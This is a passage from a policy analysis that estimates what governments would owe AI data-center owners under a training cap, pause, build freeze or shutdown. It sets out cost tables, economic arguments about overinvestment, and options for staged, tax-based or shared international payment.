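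A danger to the public doesn't reliably remove the duty to pay compensation. Denmark believed its farmed mink threatened the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines, but still paid farmers for ten years of income. Britain also paid owners for their handguns when it banned them after a massacre, while Kansas paid brewery owners nothing when it prohibited alcohol. Governments seem freer to refuse compensation when they forbid a use of property than when they order people to hand it over or destroy it, and courts make roughly the same distinction.

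Bargaining power explains much of the remaining differences in payment. Alberta wanted its power companies to build new plants, and it paid even one that had said it needed no money. It did not need Westmoreland to build anything. Germany wanted RWE and LEAG to close their plants on schedule, keep supplying power until then and not sue. The Chinese government needed nothing from tutoring companies, and no court could overrule it.

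Large AI companies would be in a fairly strong position to bargain for compensation. Governments would need them to declare their chips, admit inspectors and keep existing services running, and a company that expected payment would have less reason to hide hardware or move it abroad. Smaller lenders, landlords and suppliers could offer much less in return, and might go unpaid, as Westmoreland did, even if they lost a larger share of their money.

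The sums could weaken that position. The tobacco buyout cost $9.6 billion over ten years, whereas a shutdown of AI could strand around $1 trillion of equipment and buildings, about a hundred times as much. Some earlier governments charged cigarette makers, electricity customers or industrial polluters instead of using general taxes. Governments could charge a similar levy on the inference business that would remain under a training cap, but a shutdown would leave almost no AI revenue to tax.

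## Adding up the compensation bill

If governments shut down the world's AI data centers at the end of 2026 and paid owners only for the unrecovered cost of their equipment and buildings, the bill would be about $1.0 trillion to $1.2 trillion. Compensating shareholders for the fall in the value of their shares would cost more than 20 times as much. If governments capped training instead, paying owners only for unrecovered costs might cost as little as $20 billion, because most of the equipment would keep earning money.

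### Counting each loss once

The compensation bill should count the loss of a chip only once, even though the chip is a cloud company's asset and a lender's collateral and also supports the valuation of the lab that rents it. The chipmaker has no claim for the loss because it has already been paid for the chip.

When Semieniuk and Holden traced oil and gas losses through a network of 1.8 million companies, they recorded at each one only the part of the loss that did not pass to another company in the network:

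recorded loss = loss that reaches the company × (1 − share of the company that other companies own)

Suppose a cloud company owns 15% of a lab that loses $100 billion in value. Adding the two companies' losses gives $115 billion. The rule records $85 billion at the lab and $15 billion at the cloud company, for the correct total of $100 billion. When a loss exceeded a company's equity, the team assigned the excess to its creditors. The financial sector's share of the oil and gas loss was $438 billion when counted once, but up to $681 billion when the team added up the loss at every financial institution it passed through.

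A government could apply the rule by paying whoever legally owns the equipment and leaving the owner to settle with its lenders. About 71% of the money for existing equipment would then go to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, if their share of the equipment's value matches their share of computing capacity in Epoch AI's data. The labs' contracts for computing would not add to the bill. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments, for example, are largely promises to pay for chips and buildings that other companies own or will build.

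### Four limits and three payment rules

The narrowest rule in the table covers the unrecovered cost of physical assets, minus what they are still worth under the limit. The middle rule also covers the cost to companies of getting out of contracts that the limit had made useless. The broadest covers the whole fall in market value, which already includes the loss on equipment, so it replaces the other two.

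| Limit at the end of 2026 | Physical assets only | Assets plus contract exit costs | Full market loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent training cap | $20–290 billion | $20–460 billion | At least as much as for a pause |
| Two-year pause | $0–150 billion | $0–190 billion | $13–26 trillion |
| Permanent build freeze | $80–155 billion | $155–280 billion | $2.5–7 trillion |
| Shutdown | $1.0–1.2 trillion | $1.2–1.7 trillion | $25 trillion or more |

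The arithmetic for a shutdown is as follows.

| Part of the shutdown bill | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking, all lost | $823 billion | $823 billion |
| Finished buildings and electrical equipment, 20% to 50% lost | $94 billion | $235 billion |
| Unfinished sites | $80 billion | $155 billion |
| **Physical assets** | **$997 billion** | **$1,213 billion** |
| Minimum charges for power in the United States | $12 billion | $48 billion |
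| Leases that have not begun | $115 billion | $375 billion |
| Chip orders | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| **Assets plus contract exit costs** | **$1,224 billion** | **$1,736 billion** |

The figures for leases and chip orders are the least certain. In the earlier example, a tenant could cancel a lease worth $13 billion by paying the landlord $3 billion to $7 billion, or 23% to 54% of its value. The table applies those percentages to unstarted leases with a present value of $0.5 trillion to $0.7 trillion. The estimate for chip orders is based on Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion on the H20 when it lost about $10.5 billion of sales over two quarters. At the same ratio, cancelling two quarters of the world's chip purchases, about $230 billion, would leave roughly $100 billion of unusable parts and half-made chips.

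The high total may still include some double counting. A landlord with a half-built data center could claim for the construction and also collect an exit payment from its tenant. A government would have to deduct one from the other, which could lower the high total by up to $155 billion. The middle rule also pays for some expectation value indirectly, because a landlord's exit payment includes profit on a building the landlord has not finished.

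The other limits take fewer steps to estimate. Under a training cap, the low figure assumes customers want all the spare chips, and the high figure assumes they spend no more than before. In the second case, companies might also cancel up to a third of their orders, leases and power contracts, with exit costs of up to a third of those in a shutdown.

A two-year pause would waste part of the equipment's life. Today's chips, servers and networking would lose about $430 billion of their value to ordinary depreciation in that time, so a pause that removed 19% to 35% of profits would cost owners $80 billion to $150 billion. The pause would add little in contract costs, mainly for chip orders, because many of the leases would not start until the pause was nearly over.

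A build freeze would release most tenants from leases on buildings the landlord could no longer finish. It would still leave suppliers with unusable chips and parts, worth about $65 billion if sales fell by two thirds. Owners of unfinished American sites might owe another $10 billion to $60 billion for power lines and plants they would never use.

The market losses are much rougher estimates. The figures for a pause come from Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), which predicts a 27.8% fall in the S&P 500. The low figure is the median loss after one year, and the high figure is the largest immediate loss in its tests. The $25 trillion for a shutdown assumes that labs and AI applications lose all their value, chipmakers lose 85% of theirs, and other companies lose as much as they would in a pause. The low figure for a build freeze is the Nasdaq 100's one-day fall after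 the midterm elections, and the high figure assumes that chipmakers lose 85% of their value and other companies' values don't change.

American law would probably require less compensation than even the narrowest rule, and perhaps none except in a shutdown. If the government ordered owners to destroy their accelerators and courts treated that as a taking, the government might owe about $400 billion for those in the United States. That figure is their cost after depreciation, and their market value could be higher.

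### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time. It covers only existing equipment and buildings, so its totals for a shutdown are slightly lower than those above.

| Input | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chips may still do | Inference, with enough customers: $20–40 billion | Inference, with no extra spending: $155–290 billion | Nothing: $0.9–1.1 trillion |
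| Date of a shutdown | End of 2025: $440–510 billion | End of 2026: $0.9–1.1 trillion | End of 2027: $1.3–1.5 trillion |
| Chip life, in a shutdown | 3 years: $750–900 billion | 5 years: $0.9–1.1 trillion | 6 years: $1.0–1.1 trillion |
| Length of a pause | 1 year: $40–75 billion | 2 years: $80–150 billion | 4 years: $145–265 billion |

Permitted-use value affects the bill far more than any other factor. The same equipment loses at least 20 times as much value if it must stand idle as it does if customers take over the spare capacity. Even under a training cap, where the rules are fixed, each additional ten percentage points of lost profit adds about $82 billion. A government that wanted a smaller bill would therefore save more by keeping inference legal and finding buyers for it than by arguing about depreciation.

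The date has the next-largest effect, since a shutdown at the end of 2026 would cause twice the loss of one at the end of 2025. Chip life has the smallest effect because so much of the equipment is new.

Extending a pause from one year to four years more than triples the equipment loss but hardly changes the market loss. Share prices depend more on the rules that follow the pause than on its length. In Bayesian Investor's model, the immediate loss is $17.6 trillion if AI then improves at 75% of its unregulated speed, and $21.8 trillion if it improves at 30%.

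### How a promise to pay can raise the bill

All these estimates treat the amount of equipment as fixed. But companies decide how much to build based partly on what they expect to lose, and a promise of compensation lowers that expected loss.

In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) analysed the same problem for land that a government might need for a project. They found that if the government's decision does not depend on how owners use the land, paying no compensation is efficient and paying full compensation is inefficient. An owner who expects full compensation has no reason not to put up a building that the government may soon knock down.

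The hypothetical data center, which costs $10 billion to build, shows how this would work for AI. If p is the probability of a limit,

expected value = $12 billion − p × $7 billion

Once the probability passes 29%, the data center is worth less than it costs, and nobody should build it. But if the government has promised to pay the full $7 billion loss, the company will build it at any probability. At a 50% probability, the project is worth $8.5 billion to society, so the promise leads to an expected waste of $1.5 billion.

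The problem is harder if building also affects the government's decision. Blume and colleagues found that in that case, neither full compensation nor zero compensation is generally efficient. This probably applies to AI, because the more data centers a country has, the more a limit would cost it, so a company that feared a limit could make one less likely by building faster.

More broadly, Louis Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) saw little reason for the government to treat the risk of a new law differently from market risk. Investors already accept the risk that a rival will produce a better chip. Compensation is a form of free insurance, which leads owners to take too little care. *Uncompensated Takings*, a *Texas Law Review* article, describes a version of this view in which owners buy insurance privately. That would be difficult for AI, because a limit would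 affect every insured data center on the same day, and few insurers could cover such a loss. However, shareholders can protect themselves by owning many kinds of companies, as most index funds do.

Semieniuk and Holden describe how expected bailouts could keep unwise investment going. Some oil investors might keep funding drilling after privately concluding that demand would fall, because they expected the government to rescue them. Less careful investors would see this and assume that the prospects were still good. In AI, even if only the largest cloud companies expected a rescue, their continued investment could encourage smaller ones to borrow and build too.

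### The case for paying anyway

Perry Shapiro, one of the three economists behind the 1984 result, later argued in *Taking the Castle* that paying nothing may produce efficient investment but is neither feasible nor desirable, because people see it as unfair. For projects whose benefits all show up in land values, such as roads, he proposes basing payment on what a property would have been worth had the government not taken it. This approach would not transfer well to AI, because the benefits of avoiding an accident do not show up in the price of chips.

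Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, challenges the overinvestment result with a model in which landowners invest efficiently under any compensation rule. In that model, the landowners also authorize how much land the government acquires. Data center owners have no such role in deciding on a limit, and most of the taxpayers who would pay the compensation own no data centers, so the overinvestment result is probably a better guide for AI.

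Another argument for paying is that refusing would make capital more expensive. If investors see a 5% chance each year of an uncompensated limit that would destroy 58% of a data center's value, they will want about 2.9% a year in extra return. Kaplow's reasoning suggests that this is desirable, because the risk is real and ought to discourage some building. The argument for paying is stronger if the fear spreads to investments that the government wants, such as power lines or drug factories. Alberta paid its coal companies partly to keep the fear from spreading in this way.

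A duty to pay also forces the government to consider what a limit would cost the owners. Without it, officials might choose a shutdown when a training cap would be almost as safe. But the duty could deter officials from acting on a serious danger if the budget were tight.

Compensation may also reduce opposition. Bayesian Investor expects the economic damage from a pause to create moderate political pressure to weaken it. Losses do not have to be large to produce lobbying. Semieniuk and Holden estimate that the wealthiest 10% of American households would bear 82% of the country's oil and gas losses but lose only 0.4% of their net worth. They still expect the most exposed households to use their influence to seek compensation.

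Paying for equipment probably would not win over AI shareholders. Even the high estimate of $1.2 trillion is less than 5% of the market loss in a shutdown. The payment would matter more to lenders and landlords, whose claims are mainly on chips and buildings.

A government could avoid much of the overinvestment by promising to pay only for equipment that existed on a fixed date, as the Montreal Protocol's fund and Britain's handgun scheme did. Companies would build anything later at their own risk. Without such a date, the value covered by the promise would grow by about $45 billion a month at the current rate of building, even if the promise prompted no extra purchases. The date would work only if companies believed the government would keep to it, and Germany's nuclear settlement might lead them to expect a later government to pay more.

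The government could instead charge for the insurance. If the yearly chance of a $7 billion loss were 5%, the owner of the hypothetical data center would pay $350 million a year. The owner would then have to consider the risk of a limit before building another. But nobody knows the true probability, and the government would influence that probability as well as set the premium.

### The bill in proportion

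About 72% of AI computing is in the United States, so the American part of the $1.0–1.2 trillion bill for a shutdown would be roughly $720 billion to $870 billion. That is 2% to 3% of US GDP (about $32 trillion) and 10% to 12% of annual federal spending. If Congress borrowed all of it in one year, that year's deficit would rise by about 40% or a little more. The worldwide bill would be similar to a year of the industry's investment, since Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

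Market losses are far larger relative to the economy. A payment of $20 trillion would equal more than 60% of US GDP, or nearly three years of federal spending, which no government could realistically pay in cash.

In 2008, Congress authorized $700 billion to rescue banks and other companies, nearly 5% of that year's GDP. The Treasury paid out about $443 billion, mostly in return for shares and loans, and the final cost was around $31 billion. If the government paid compensation for a shutdown, by contrast, it would get almost nothing it could later sell. The 2008 crisis also shows that losses of this size can spread. Semieniuk and Holden cite estimates that the crisis began with $250 billion to $500 billion of mispriced housing assets in the financial sector. A shutdown would destroy at least twice that much in AI equipment and buildings. But profitable technology companies own most of it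 and could absorb losses that would have ruined a bank.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, provides a different comparison. It starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. The main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction, of which spending could remove at most half, and assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, even if future generations are given no weight.

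Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, or about $2.6 trillion for the United States today. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mainly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

At the same value of life, saving all 340 million Americans would be worth $3,400 trillion. A compensation payment of $1.2 trillion would therefore break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.035 percentage points, or about one chance in 2,800. A $25 trillion payment would have to reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

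Compensation looks cheap in these comparisons, but Jones considers spending that directly reduces risk, whereas compensation only moves money from taxpayers to owners. It reduces risk only if it makes possible a limit that would otherwise fail. The limit would also delay the benefits of more capable AI. Jones's calculation leaves out this delay because it assumes that companies will develop AI in any case.

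### How countries could share the bill

If each country paid for the equipment on its territory, a shutdown would cost the United States up to $870 billion, China $100 billion to $120 billion and all other countries together $180 billion to $220 billion. This assumes that unfinished sites are spread across countries in the same way as existing computing.

Some of that money would go to foreign companies. Semieniuk and Holden found that Britain's oil and gas losses were nine times as large when they counted them by company headquarters instead of by oil field. Nigeria and Kazakhstan passed on more than half of their losses to foreign companies. AI losses would tend to move to the United States, because American cloud companies own many data centers abroad.

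Compensation could be a heavy burden for a small host country. The 473-megawatt site in Johor probably cost at least $16 billion to build and equip, and a shutdown would destroy about $12 billion to $13 billion of its value if it were new. That is close to 3% of Malaysia's yearly output, a larger share than the United States would pay for all its data centers. Malaysia would have good reason to ask the owner's home country to pay instead.

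Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which make chips and chipmaking equipment, would lose important export sales but receive little from a fund that paid only for data centers. A worldwide limit would need their cooperation, so they could demand a share of the money anyway. A common fund like the Montreal Protocol's could include them, with contributions based on national income rather than on where the chips are.

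### Paying without a single cash transfer

A tax write-off would be the simplest form of help, but in the United States it would be worth little. A company that deducts a $100 loss from its taxable profit saves $21 at the federal rate. Since late January 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment in its first year. Chips bought in 2025 and 2026 make up about 88% of the remaining value of all AI chips, so American owners have already taken the deduction on most of their equipment. A cash payment for the same chips would usually be taxable, so the government would get some of it back.

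A tax credit reduces the tax bill dollar for dollar. Congress could spread it over several years and give it only to companies that let inspectors in. The credit would be of little use to a lab with no taxable profit unless the lab could sell it to another company.

Staged payments would make a large bill easier to manage. Ten yearly payments of $100 billion would each cost the United States about 1.4% of its present yearly spending. At a 10% discount rate, they would be worth only $614 billion to the owners at the start. The government would save less than the owners lost, because it borrows more cheaply. At 5% interest, the payments would have a present value of $772 billion to the government. Yearly payments would particularly suit a pause of unknown length, because the government could pay for each year that the equipment lost income and stop when the pause ended.

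A government could also buy the spare computing under a training cap, much as Ramzanali proposes doing after a crash. At OpenAI's average 2025 cost of $13 billion per gigawatt, renting 18% to 33% of America's AI capacity would cost about $57 billion to $105 billion a year. That is a quarter to a half of the $200 billion that Congress already spends on research and development, according to Schneier and Sanders in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. The price would probably be lower under a cap, but the government would waste much of the money if scientists and public agencies couldn't use that much computing.

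Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the government to take over the leading labs if investors abandon them. It would run research in national laboratories and computing as a public utility, and executives and shareholders would not get a generous payout. They propose this for a market collapse, but the government could do the same after a training cap. It could pay off some of a lab's debts in return for its shares, then recover part of the cost from customers who still wanted the existing models. A shutdown would rule out that recovery because the lab would have nothing left to sell.
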